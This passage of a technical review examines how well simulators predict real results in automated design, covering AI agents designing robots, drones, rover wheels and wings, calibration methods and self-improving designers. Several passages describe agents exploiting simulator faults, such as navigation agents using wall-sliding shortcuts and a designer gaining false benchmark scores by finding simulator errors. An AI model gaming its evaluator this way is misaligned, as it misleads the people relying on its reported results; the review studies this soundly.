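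When a robot had failed partway across, agents usually replaced its mechanism, and all seven robots changed this way crossed. When a robot had barely started, agents usually adjusted the existing machine, and five of seven crossed.

The study had no comparison group of agents that redesigned without seeing the videos, and some new designs would have worked anyway. The redesigns removed 13 failures. If 18 fresh designs had each succeeded at the original rate for their own obstacle, only about eight would have crossed. By this rough estimate, redesigning with the videos fixed about five more robots than a second attempt without them would have. Using the average success rate of 73% would raise the expected number of crossings from eight to 13, but most of the failures were on the obstacles that were hardest to simulate.

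Part of that gain may come from a stricter test, because each redesign also had to pass at least three of five simulations with random changes to motor speed, torque and starting position. Nehme and colleagues think the gain came mainly from redesigning after watching the failure, but they did not measure how much the simulator corrections contributed.

The 93% measures recovery from a known failure, because the agents had seen their robots fail on the same course used for the retest. It does not predict how often their next designs would work on a new obstacle. The researchers also did not run the loop on any failures from level 3, which had the lowest success rate.

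The researchers did not build the single-obstacle robots that failed in simulation, because they expected most of them to fail in reality too. The results therefore show which designs the simulator wrongly passed, but not which it wrongly rejected. Rejecting good designs also holds back a search, and the 66% figure does not measure how often that happened.

### Do the agents rank the same in reality?

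In a separate task, each agent had 300 simulations to design one robot that could cross all ten obstacles at level 1, with a different motor program for each obstacle. The researchers tested these four robots on all ten real courses, including those the robots had failed in simulation.

| Agent | Single-obstacle tasks passed in simulation (of 30) | Of those, crossed in reality | One robot for all: simulation (of 10) | One robot for all: reality (of 10) |
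|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 24 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 14 | 5 | 6 |

*Simulated and real results for each agent (Nehme and colleagues).*

In the task with one robot for all obstacles, GPT-6 Astra came first in simulation but third in reality, behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The four robots together made 19 crossings in both simulation and reality, so the simulator was accurate on average even though the ranking changed. In the single-obstacle tasks, Opus 5.5 led in simulation and GPT-6 Astra led in reality.

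These reversals are weak evidence about the agents. Each agent produced one all-obstacle robot, and every score changed by one obstacle. If a robot has a 50% chance of clearing each of ten obstacles, its total will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A researcher would need nearly 400 tests of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 60%.

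The two robots that did better in reality had also come close to passing in simulation. Opus 5.5's robot failed the bumps in its official simulation but passed when the researchers scored the same design again, and in 7 of 10 slightly altered repeats. GPT-6.1 Sol's robot crossed the gap with a drop when it started as planned and failed only when it started 50 milliseconds late.

Sonnet 5.5 came last in all four columns. The simulator may therefore have been good enough to identify a clearly weaker agent, but it could not rank the other three.

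### A drone and a set of rover wheels

*Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (Arza, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-rotor drone whose side arms fold when they touch the edges of a narrow gap. An optimiser adjusted 26 numbers that set the drone's shape and the stiffness of its joints. It tried 800 designs in about 18 hours on a laptop, scoring each by how often the drone got through gaps 15 to 25 centimetres wide. The best of the 50 initial designs succeeded in 15% of its simulated flights, and the final design in 79%.

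The researchers built the final design. It folded from 31.3 to 14.1 centimetres and flew through a 15-centimetre gap at about 2 metres per second. They then compared 50 real flights through a 20-centimetre gap with 50 simulated ones. The simulator underestimated the median peak tilt by 42% and the median peak rotation speed by 15%.

Most of this error came from simple physical differences between the simulated drone and the finished one. The finished drone was 20% heavier, its moments of inertia differed by 10% to 18%, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. When the researchers updated the simulator with the measured mass and inertia and a motor response fitted to flight records, the errors fell to 4% for tilt and 6% for rotation speed.

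The design worked despite the original error partly because the optimiser had used a strict rule during the search, under which any drone that strayed more than 30 degrees from its intended attitude near the gap counted as a crash, even if it could have recovered. In the real flight through the 15-centimetre gap, the drone tilted to 94 degrees and dropped 0.56 metres below the centre of the gap, then recovered. That flight would probably have counted as a crash under this rule, but it achieved what the designers wanted. The researchers had also retuned the controller for the real drone, so the result does not come from the simulated design alone.

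Angled approaches, which the search had not included, exposed a mechanical weakness. A side arm dislocated in 1 of 20 flights at 30 degrees and in 3 of 20 at 35 degrees. At 40 degrees the drone did not get through in several attempts, although simple geometry would allow angles up to about 45 degrees.

Arza and colleagues built only the winning design, so their experiment cannot show whether the simulator ranked the candidates correctly. Unjhawala, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tested a simulator's ranking in *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations*. They simulated 2,000 wheel designs on a small rover pulling a load through loose sand. Then they 3D-printed the wheels ranked 1st, 100th and 1,000th, and timed the real rover with each.

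| Rank in simulation | Wheel radius | Simulated time | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 cm | 2.31 s | 8.0 s |
| 100 | 8 cm | 2.63 s | 10.3 s |
| 1,000 | 5 cm | 3.20 s | 15.0 s |

*Time to cross the sand with each set of wheels (Unjhawala and colleagues).*

The real rover took 3.5 to 4.7 times as long as the simulated one, but the order of the times was the same. Unjhawala and colleagues had not expected the times to match, because they had not calibrated the simulated sand against real sand. The real rover also pulled a 3-kilogram trailer, while the simulated one pulled against a constant force of 25 newtons.

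This ranking was easy to get right, because wheel radius alone explained about 77% of the variation in the simulated scores and the best wheel had nearly twice the radius of the worst. Three wheels would also fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The result is reasonable evidence that the simulator can distinguish a good wheel from a poor one, but nobody tested whether it can distinguish the best wheel from the second best, which an optimiser has to do near the end of its search.

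### Designs that fly, and designs that nobody can build

A successful demonstration may provide no information about the size of the gap. *Machine Optimised Flying Wing Design With FreeCAD* (Hinchliffe, 2026) describes a tailless flying-wing glider. A program adjusted 11 shape parameters and tested each version in CFD. The designers then cut the final wing from foam with a hot wire, and an experienced pilot flew it.

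The flight is evidence that the CFD was not badly wrong about whether the glider could fly. But Hinchliffe gives no measured glide performance to compare with the prediction, and a skilled pilot can compensate for some design faults. To find out whether the optimisation improved the glider, the designers would have to fly it against an earlier version and measure the performance of both.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, used agents running on GPT-5 to design continuum robots, which bend along their length like a tentacle when motors pull on tendons inside them. The agents produced 15 designs for each of 14 tasks. On average, 96.2% of the designs were valid, meaning they ran in the simulator without breaking down and looked like plausible continuum robots to a human inspector. After each design was trained to control its body, an average of 26.7% succeeded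 at the task. The success rate ranged from 79% for pushing a button to zero for brushing a wall with controlled force.

The researchers chose three successful designs to print and assemble, and all three could do their catching or grasping tasks. They compared the real and simulated movements only by eye. The three are also a favourable sample, because their tasks provided a large base with room for the motors.

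Other designs did well in simulation but could not be built as drawn. Some had tendons that ran straight through body parts to connect distant points. Others relied on motors with more power for their size than nearly any real motor. These designs have no real performance to measure, so the simulator error e(x) is undefined for them. The 96.2% figure measures validity in the simulator, and the share that an engineer could build must be lower.

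Nehme and colleagues avoided most of this problem by checking each design against building rules before simulating it. Agents could use only parts that were in the box, every part had to have a real joint to the rest, and no two parts could overlap. Such a checker can reject an impossible tendon before the search produces designs that depend on it, but it cannot detect a joint that fits correctly and then pulls apart under load.

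### When an error reverses a choice

Suppose that design b scores higher than design a in simulation. From the earlier equation for gains, a is really the better design if

e(b) − e(a) > s(b) − s(a).

As with any gain, only the difference between the simulator's two errors affects the comparison between two rover wheels. The simulator underestimated the top wheel's time by 5.7 seconds and the 100th wheel's by 7.7. Both errors are many times larger than the 0.32 seconds that separated the wheels in simulation. The order held because the simulator underestimated the worse wheel's time by more, so the better wheel's real advantage was larger than its simulated one.

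Whether an error differs between designs depends on its cause. Errors with a shared cause tend to shift all the scores together. For example, every drone the optimiser considered had the same kind of motors, so a motor delay would have affected all of them, though perhaps not equally. Similarly, the rover's sand was the same for every wheel.

A simulator that leaves out one way designs can fail will overrate some designs more than others. For example, if stud joints cannot come apart in the simulator, it will overrate a robot whose battery hangs from two studs, but may be accurate for one whose battery is pinned in place. A search will then favour the first robot if it is lighter or simpler. Allowing physically impossible tendon routes has the same effect, because it benefits only the designs that use them.

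In a pass-or-fail test, a small error in the simulation can reverse the result. A robot that drives on all its wheels can climb a slope without slipping only if the tangent of the slope's angle is less than the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is 0.39 in simulation but 0.30 in reality, the steepest slope the robot can climb drops from about 21 degrees to about 17. The robot would pass on a 10-degree slope in both cases, but on a 19-degree slope it would pass in simulation and fail in reality. This is probably one reason why fewer simulated passes held up in reality at level 3, where the obstacles left the robots less margin.

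The learned simulator was better at ranking robots that had cleared the threshold. For 48 robots that crossed both in simulation and in reality, the rank correlation between simulated and real crossing times was 0.78.

Optimisation tends to create the conditions for a reversal because, as a search converges, the leading scores get closer together and the designs approach the simulator's limits. Nehme and colleagues asked their agents to make a passing robot as light as possible in one task and as fast as possible in another. The agents cut the median mass to between 52% and 70% of the original and the median crossing time to between 22% and 58%, often by removing structure that the simulated robot did not need. The two tasks used 11,689 of the 16,427 simulations. The researchers did not build the resulting designs, so the 66% success rate applies to robots that only had to pass, not to those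 optimised to the simulator's limits.

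## Correcting and scoring a simulator with a few real tests

A physical test of one design measures the simulator's error for that design. Few projects can afford many such tests, so engineers also use each result to learn about designs nobody has built. They can use the measurements to correct the simulator or to score how well its results match reality.

### Fitting a simulator to measurements

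The standard statistical model for correcting a simulator comes from a 2001 paper by Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan. For each tested design x,

y(x) = s(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here y is the measurement, θ stands for the simulator's adjustable parameters, such as a friction coefficient, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ(x) is the error that remains at the best parameter values. It equals the simulator error e(x) with its sign reversed.

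Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated θ and δ together. They represented δ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar designs have similar discrepancies and whose predictions become less certain further from the tested designs. Adding the estimated δ to the simulator's output gives a corrected prediction. Multifidelity search corrects a surrogate with CFD results in much the same way. Without δ, the fitted parameters take wrong values to make up for physics missing from the simulator, as *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains.

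The weakness of the model is that many combinations of θ and δ fit the same measurements. Suppose a simulator predicts the force that resists a small delivery robot. It includes rolling friction, θ, but leaves out air resistance. The true force in newtons at a speed of v metres per second is 2 + 0.1v², and an engineer measures it at speeds from 1 to 3. Two explanations fit perfectly:

- θ = 2 and δ(v) = 0.1v²
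- θ = 2.9 and δ(v) = 0.1v² − 0.9

More measurements of the same kind cannot separate them, because the two sums are equal at every speed. The same is true of any simulator, since a change in δ can always cancel the effect of a change in θ. The fit then depends on what the engineer assumed about δ beforehand. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that this assumption can affect the estimate of θ however much data the engineer collects.

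Measurement noise causes a similar problem. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) finds that a model can fit the same data with more noise and a smaller discrepancy, or the reverse. Measuring the same design several times helps, because the spread of the results shows directly how large the noise is.

### Why a fit to old designs may fail on new ones

The confusion does little harm between the tested speeds, where both explanations predict the same force. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is still widely regarded as the best for this kind of interpolation. But suppose the next robot has to travel at 6 metres per second, where the true force is 5.6 newtons. Far from the data, a Gaussian process usually returns to its starting assumption. That assumption is often that δ is zero, so the corrected prediction drifts back to θ alone, either 2 or 2.9 newtons. An engineer who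 knew that the simulator was missing air resistance and gave δ the form kv² would predict 5.6 newtons.

A design search keeps moving to new designs, where the correction is least reliable. An optimiser that searches with the corrected simulator will also favour designs whose performance the correction overestimates, so the optimiser's curse returns.

One remedy is to measure a parameter on its own. The engineer could tow the robot at walking pace or slower, where air resistance is negligible. RoboBuilder's bench tests similarly measured the holding torque of a single pin. Measuring several outputs or operating conditions can also help separate the parameters from the discrepancy.

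Another remedy is a mathematical condition called an orthogonality constraint, which stops δ from explaining anything that a change in θ could explain. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) and *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) both describe it. In the robot example, it would set θ to about 2.43, the constant that best fits the forces between 1 and 3 metres per second. This answer is unique, but it isn't the true rolling friction of 2.

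With very few tests, engineers may have to simplify the fit. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of 3D printing, fits only the parameters that affect the output most. It also leaves δ out of the first fit and then models the remaining error separately. This is practical, but the parameter values from the first fit may still make up for physics missing from the simulator.

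Physical tests can also show how to improve on the simulator's optimum. Any slope in real performance at that point comes from δ, and engineers can estimate it by comparing tests of the optimum and a neighbouring design. Doing this for each of the 38 numbers that describe a WingBench wing would take 39 wind-tunnel models, about three times as many as Boeing expected to test for the 787. In practice, engineers would have to pick a few directions in which they suspect the simulator is wrong.

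### A coding agent that corrects its simulator

A coding agent can correct a simulator by editing its code and settings after each physical trial. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *SimEX* to write control programs for a two-armed robot. The robot's hardware stayed the same, but an agent that designs machines could use the same loop.

The agent first practised in a rough simulation of the workspace, inventing its own tasks and building up a library of code for seeing and moving. It then had five trials on the real robot for each task, about ten minutes of robot time. After each trial:

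1. The system replayed the same program in the simulator.
2. If the replay did not reproduce what had mattered in the real trial, the agent edited the simulator and replayed the program again until it did.
3. The agent wrote down possible causes of the failure and prepared four candidate repairs.
4. It ran the repairs and the existing code in the corrected simulator, both on the replayed trial and on five new test scenes.
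5. It chose a version for the next real trial, using its own judgement of how far to trust each simulated result.

Hu and colleagues then froze the code and ran ten new real trials per task. The robot put plates in a box in all ten trials, folded a towel in eight and scanned barcodes in eight. They also tested four other methods, including one that repaired its programs from real trials alone, and the best of these succeeded in 3 of 30 trials.

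The results do not show how much the simulator corrections contributed. In a larger comparison, where a second simulator stood in for reality, the full method succeeded in 85% of barcode trials, while a version that repaired the code directly, without using the simulator between trials, succeeded in 58%. That version also lacked the written hypotheses and the screening of repairs, so the 27-point difference reflects the combined effect of three changes.

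Like a Kennedy–O'Hagan fit, the replay step can match real data with a correction that is physically wrong. If a towel slips in reality but not in simulation, the agent could lower the friction, weaken the grip or move the contact point, and any of these edits might reproduce that one trial. The fresh trials tested the control programs, not the corrected simulators, so nobody knows whether the edits were physically right.

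*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts SimEX with F4R, a system that rebuilds each real failure as a new simulated scene. F4R keeps the scene only if the current controller fails there too, then retrains the controller. The scenes are useful for training, but because they were all chosen for failures, they would be a poor guide to how often the robot fails in normal use.

### Three measures of predictivity

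Engineers score a simulator by testing several designs or controllers in both simulation and reality and comparing the results. They commonly use three measures for the comparison.

The **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and a value of 1 means all the points lie on a line that slopes upwards.

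The **rank correlation** (Spearman's) uses only the two orderings. If d is the difference between a design's simulated and real ranks, and there are n designs with no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the **mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV), which measures how much real performance differs between designs that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. The violation for each design i is the largest real difference |rᵢ − rⱼ| between it and any design j that the simulator misorders relative to it, or zero if there is none. MMRV is the average violation across all designs, so lower is better.

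Li and colleagues point out that the Pearson correlation depends on how widely the designs vary. Suppose the simulator's errors are independent of real performance and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the expected correlation is about 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, it is about 0.45, even though the simulator is just as accurate. Late in a search the leading designs perform similarly, so a correlation measured on a mixture of good and bad designs will overstate how well the simulator can tell them apart.

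Rank correlation has a different fault. It treats all swaps of neighbouring ranks alike. In the invented example below, two simulators each make one such swap.

| | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Design 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Design 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Design 4 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
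| MMRV | | 0.025 | 0.15 |

Simulator A does better on Pearson correlation and MMRV, but it ranks design 2 first, which is 5 points worse than the best. Simulator B ranks the best design first and misorders two designs that nobody would choose. For choosing a winner, the most relevant figure is the loss, which is the real performance of the best design minus that of the design the simulator ranks first.

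Of the three standard measures, MMRV is the most useful for this purpose because it limits the loss. If the simulator picks the wrong winner, the chosen design and the truly best one each add at least the loss to the sum, so

loss ≤ n × MMRV / 2.

For simulator A the limit is 5 points, which is exactly what the choice costs. The two correlations give no such limit.

### How well robot simulators have scored

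In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an early study of how well simulation predicts real performance, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found that a simulator could be nearly useless for comparing controllers. They tested nine navigation agents on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of the same room. Nearly all the agents reached their goals almost every time in simulation, but their success rates varied widely in reality. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18.

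Part of the cause was a fault in the simulator that the agents had learned to exploit. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, which let it take shortcuts around obstacles, while the real robot stopped on contact. Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no noise, the correlation rose to 0.844.

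Kadian and colleagues chose that setting using the same nine agents and real runs that produced the 0.844, so the figure is probably too high for new agents. Turning sliding off makes sense because the real robot does not slide. Removing all the movement noise is harder to justify, since real robots do not move exactly as commanded, and the researchers suspect that their noise model was wrong. On a second score, which also rewarded short paths, both versions of the simulator ranked the agent that did best in reality first, the original by 0.01 and the tuned version by 0.06.

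*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) also found that simulated results tracked real-robot results better when the simulation matched the real experiment. The correlation between the two was −0.475 for a general simulated benchmark and 0.895 for simulations that copied the real set-up.

Li and colleagues' simulator, SIMPLER, copies scenes in which researchers had already tested real robot arms. Li and colleagues adjusted the simulated arm until recorded commands produced the recorded motion, and used photographs of the real background. On three tasks with six controllers, the average Pearson correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. By the limit above, the real success rate of the controller that scored highest in simulation would be at most 17 percentage points below that of the best controller, on average. One of the six controllers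 was taken from the very start of its training, which widened the range of success rates and probably raised the correlation.

SIMPLER did much worse in a later comparison, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which used five newer controllers on different tasks. Its average correlation was 0.40 and its MMRV 0.128, compared with 0.785 and 0.030 for REALM, a more realistic simulator. The comparison varied the lighting, layout, instruction wording and objects. The controller ranked first in SIMPLER was still the best in real tests under two of the three kinds of change SIMPLER covered, and the one ranked first in REALM was the best under three of four. Always choosing the controller π0.5 would also have been right three times out of four, so when one controller is usually best, identifying it is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

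Some recent simulators are world models, neural networks trained on video. Given a camera image and a robot's commands, a world model generates the images that should follow, and a second AI model judges whether the robot succeeded. *WorldGym* reports that success rates in its world model correlate highly with real ones. PaperNotes' summary of the paper gives the correlation as 0.78.

In an earlier version of that work, the world model overrated a controller that behaved in unfamiliar ways, a weakness that matters for automated search. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, treated a conventional simulator as the truth. Their world model underrated a familiar controller, predicting an average success rate of 0.42 over four groups of tasks when the true rate was 0.67. They then added random noise to the controller's commands, so that it behaved in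 ways the world model had not been trained on. At the lowest noise level, the true success rate fell to 0.09, but the world model predicted 0.50.

The world model ranked the three noisy versions correctly among themselves. But if the averages are comparable, it rated a nearly useless noisy controller above the original. The uncertainties are large enough that this reversal could be chance, but the model clearly overrated the noisy controller. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns more generally that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a fault.

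Newer world models score higher. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 pairs of controller and task. Training on failed attempts lowered the success rate that the fitted line predicts for a controller that always fails in reality from about 18% to 11%. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six controllers. That world model received each controller's sequence of actions, so the controllers did not have to react to the images it generated.

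A simulator that scores well on one task may not score well on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on a humanoid robot that swept up rubbish and collected clothes, and found that which model was most accurate depended on the task.

### Combining many simulations with a few paired tests

A correlation does not say how often real designs will work. Prediction-powered inference estimates this by running a few designs both in simulation and in reality, and many more in simulation alone. Let f be a simulated result and Y the real one, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With N simulated trials and n paired trials,

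estimate = (mean of the N simulated results) + (mean of Y − f over the n pairs).

If the simulator passes 78% of all designs, and the real pass rate in the paired tests is 10 points lower than the simulated one, the estimated real pass rate is 68%. Even a bad simulator does not bias this estimate, because its average error cancels, as long as the paired designs are a random sample of the designs the engineer wants to know about.

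A bad simulator does make the estimate less precise. When the two sets of trials are separate, the squared standard error is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With unlimited simulation, the first term disappears. Real tests alone give a squared standard error of Var(Y)/n, so simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do.

Two invented cases with 20 paired tests show how much this matters. The difference between the two results in each test is −1, 0 or 1, so the variance of the differences is the share of tests where the results disagree minus the square of the mean difference.

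| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 16 | 16 |
| Passes in reality | 12 | 14 |
| Tests that disagree | 6 | 2 |
| Variance of the differences | 6/20 − 0.2² = 0.26 | 2/20 − 0.1² = 0.09 |
| Standard error with simulation | √(0.26/20) = 0.114 | √(0.09/20) = 0.067 |
| Variance of the real results | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Standard error from real tests alone | √(0.24/20) = 0.110 | √(0.21/20) = 0.102 |

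In case 1, unlimited simulation adds nothing, and the engineer would do slightly better to ignore it. In case 2, 20 real tests with simulation are as precise as about 47 without it, because 0.09/20 and 0.21/47 are both about 0.0045.

The benefit in case 2 depends on very few tests. Suppose the totals were the same but the simulator disagreed with four tests instead of two, with three wrong passes and one wrong failure. The standard error would be 0.097, and nearly all the benefit would be gone. With 20 pairs, an engineer can only roughly estimate how much the simulations help.

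In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried this method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired objects at a time and hundreds to thousands of simulated ones. For one controller, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position for that controller, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared.

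Their guarantee assumes that the real and simulated objects come from the same population. This was only approximately true in the experiment, because most of the simulated objects came from an online library that the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones.

An older method, control variates, weights the simulated results by how well they predict the real ones. In case 1, the ideal weight would reduce the standard error to about 0.102, a little better than ignoring the simulator. But the engineer must estimate the weight from the same few tests, and Badithela and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals can miss the true value more often than they should.

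### Which designs to test

Which designs to test depends on what engineers want to know. To estimate how often an automated designer's output works, they need a random sample of everything it produces. The average result from that sample is a poor guide to the top-scoring design. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the simulator's average error was zero, but the winner's score was too high by about 4.6 drag counts, which twenty random tests would not reveal.

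To find the best design, engineers should test several of the top scorers. In the same example, testing the ten highest scorers and keeping the one that does best raises the expected real gain from 4.6 counts to about 6.0, if the tests are accurate.

Some real tests should go to designs that the simulator rejected, because otherwise nobody can find out how many of them would have worked. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a controller that did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting a toy aubergine in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot. In RoboBuilder, nobody built the 34 rejected single-obstacle robots, so the share of all 120 that would have crossed could be anywhere from 48% to 76%.

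If engineers test a larger share of the rejected designs than of the accepted ones, they have to weight each group's results by its share of all designs. Suppose a simulator accepts 800 designs and rejects 200, and engineers build ten from each group at random. Seven of the ten accepted designs work, and two of the ten rejected designs do. The estimated real pass rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%. Without weighting, nine successes in 20 would give 45%.

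With these success rates, dividing the tests equally gives the overall estimate a standard error of 0.119, compared with 0.100 for testing 16 accepted designs and four rejected ones. But four tests are too few to learn much about the rejected group. Even if ten rejected designs were tested and all failed, the true success rate in that group could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The most useful tests for correcting the simulator are those where the gap between simulation and reality is uncertain and could change which design ranks first. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the gap is larger, but leave the method for future work. Engineers who concentrate trials this way also have to record each design's chance of being selected for testing, so that they can weight the results if they later want an average.

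The number of real trials per design limits what these comparisons can show. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a company report, argues that a simulation need not match real success rates if it leads to the same decisions. The company ran 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials for each version of its controllers. With 100 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7. The real tests therefore cannot confirm a simulated ranking of versions that differ by a few points.

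### Keeping some tests for validation

Engineers cannot validate a simulator with the tests they used to fit it, because the fit has already adjusted to those results, including their noise. Suppose an engineer fits a linear correction with p adjustable numbers to n measurements, and the only remaining error is noise with variance σ². The expected mean squared error is

σ²(1 − p/n) on the measurements used for fitting, and

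σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh measurements of the same designs.

With ten adjustable numbers and 20 tests, these are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ². By this measure, the simulator looks three times as accurate as it is, even before anyone tries it on a new design.

Choosing between versions of a simulator, as Kadian and colleagues did when they searched over 22 settings, has the same effect as fitting one. A coding agent can try far more versions, and the validation results become less independent each time it looks at them and edits the simulator again. The agent should therefore not see the validation tests until it has finished editing. The same applies to the paired tests in prediction-powered inference. If the agent has tuned the simulator to match those pairs, the differences between simulated and real results will be too small, and the estimate will be biased and look more precise than it is.

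A project with very few tests can still use each one to both score and correct the simulator, provided the scoring comes first. The engineers record the simulator's prediction before the test, compare it with the measurement, and only then use the measurement to correct the simulator. The comparison is evidence about the version that made the prediction, so the corrected version needs a new test, on a design from later in the search than any used for the correction.

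## What a simulated benchmark shows about a self-improving designer

Correcting a simulator makes its scores more accurate for a given designer. A self-improving system also changes the designer, and it usually decides which changes to keep by running a simulated benchmark. The benchmark is a fixed set of design tasks that a simulator scores. If the score keeps rising, how much will the machines the system designs improve?

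### One cycle of self-improvement

In each cycle, the system changes part of itself, repeats the benchmark tasks, and keeps the change if its average score rises. It might change its code, for example by adding a tool that checks a shape before meshing. It might also rewrite its notes on past failures, retrain its language model on its own successful runs, or retrain the surrogate that screens its designs. The simulator that produces the final score stays the same.

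In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this cycle on a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so they used benchmark scores instead. In each iteration, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions that scored well and had few descendants. That version studied the logs of its own attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then tried ten programming tasks, or up to 200 if it did well.

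Over 80 iterations, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The best version could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and it made several attempts at a task and chose the best. The language model inside the agent stayed the same. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every change, progress tapered off early, which suggests that the later versions were better at improving the agent.

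The system also kept versions whose scores had fallen, as long as they could still edit code. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule of keeping only improvements would have ended that lineage.

A coding benchmark tests the same skill that a coding agent uses to rewrite itself, but a program can become better at designing wings without becoming better at rewriting its own code. In *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement*, Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the second ability directly. They argue for humanoid robots whose bodies and controllers improve together, with experience from each design also improving the search for the next. They would count it as progress if this experience reduced the resources needed to find better robots on held-out design problems. This is a position paper with no experiments.

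The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to Zhang and colleagues' system. The machine guides its search with a score for a whole clade, meaning a version and its descendants. This score still comes from benchmark results, so any fault in the benchmark affects it too.

Suppose a change raises a wing designer's average score by 2%, and repeated runs show that the rise is not due to chance. The new version is then better, on these tasks, at finding wings that this simulator scores highly. On WingBench, for example, it would be better at finding wings that score well in one RANS program with one set of mesh settings. To support a claim about other tasks, researchers would need scores on tasks that played no part in choosing the change. For a claim about real wings, they would need evidence about how the simulator error has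 changed.

### What averaging over many tasks removes

Write d for a designer, S(d) for its average simulated score over n tasks, R(d) for the average real performance of the same designs, and B(d) for their average simulator error. If a change turns designer d into d′, then

S(d′) − S(d) = [R(d′) − R(d)] + [B(d′) − B(d)].

This has the same form as the equation for two designs, but averaging makes the last bracket easier to control. The error on each task has two parts. One is a bias, b(d), that affects all of the designer's winning designs. The other varies independently from task to task, with standard deviation τ. The average error is then b(d) plus a random part with standard deviation

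τ / √n.

If τ is 5% of the score, averaging over 100 tasks cuts the random part tenfold, to 0.5%. The difference between two versions then has a standard deviation of 0.5% × √2, or about 0.7%. A real gain of 2% could not be distinguished from noise on a single task, but over 100 tasks it is nearly three times the standard deviation.

A bias that is the same for both versions of the designer cancels when their scores are compared, just as it does between two designs. This is the best argument for simulated benchmarks, because a simulator can measure progress well even if it is inaccurate about every design.

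Picking the version with the highest score does not inflate the reported gain much either. If a system tries 100 equally good versions, and each score has an independent random error of 0.5%, the best score will be about 1.25% above the average. Luck alone therefore does not explain a reported gain of 20%.

More attempts at each task can also raise a score without any learning. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 17 long tasks. The model had 12 hours per task, either as one continuous run or as six fresh two-hour runs with only the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh runs 36.1, so experience from earlier in the run raised the score by about 7 points compared with starting again.

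EdgeBench has 134 tasks, from software engineering to mathematics and games. Progress on single tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all tasks followed a smooth curve, with a mean R² of 0.998. This illustrates how well averaging removes noise, but a simulator with a large bias could produce an equally smooth curve.

Many improvements also have little to do with the simulator's physics. Most CFD requests in WingBench returned no score, so a designer that learned to prepare its meshes properly could get more scores from the same allowance. That skill would probably help with another simulator too.

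### When the bias changes with the designer

Averaging over tasks cannot remove a change in the bias. If a new version is better at finding the simulator's errors, its designs will benefit from those errors on every task, and adding tasks will only measure the false gain more precisely.

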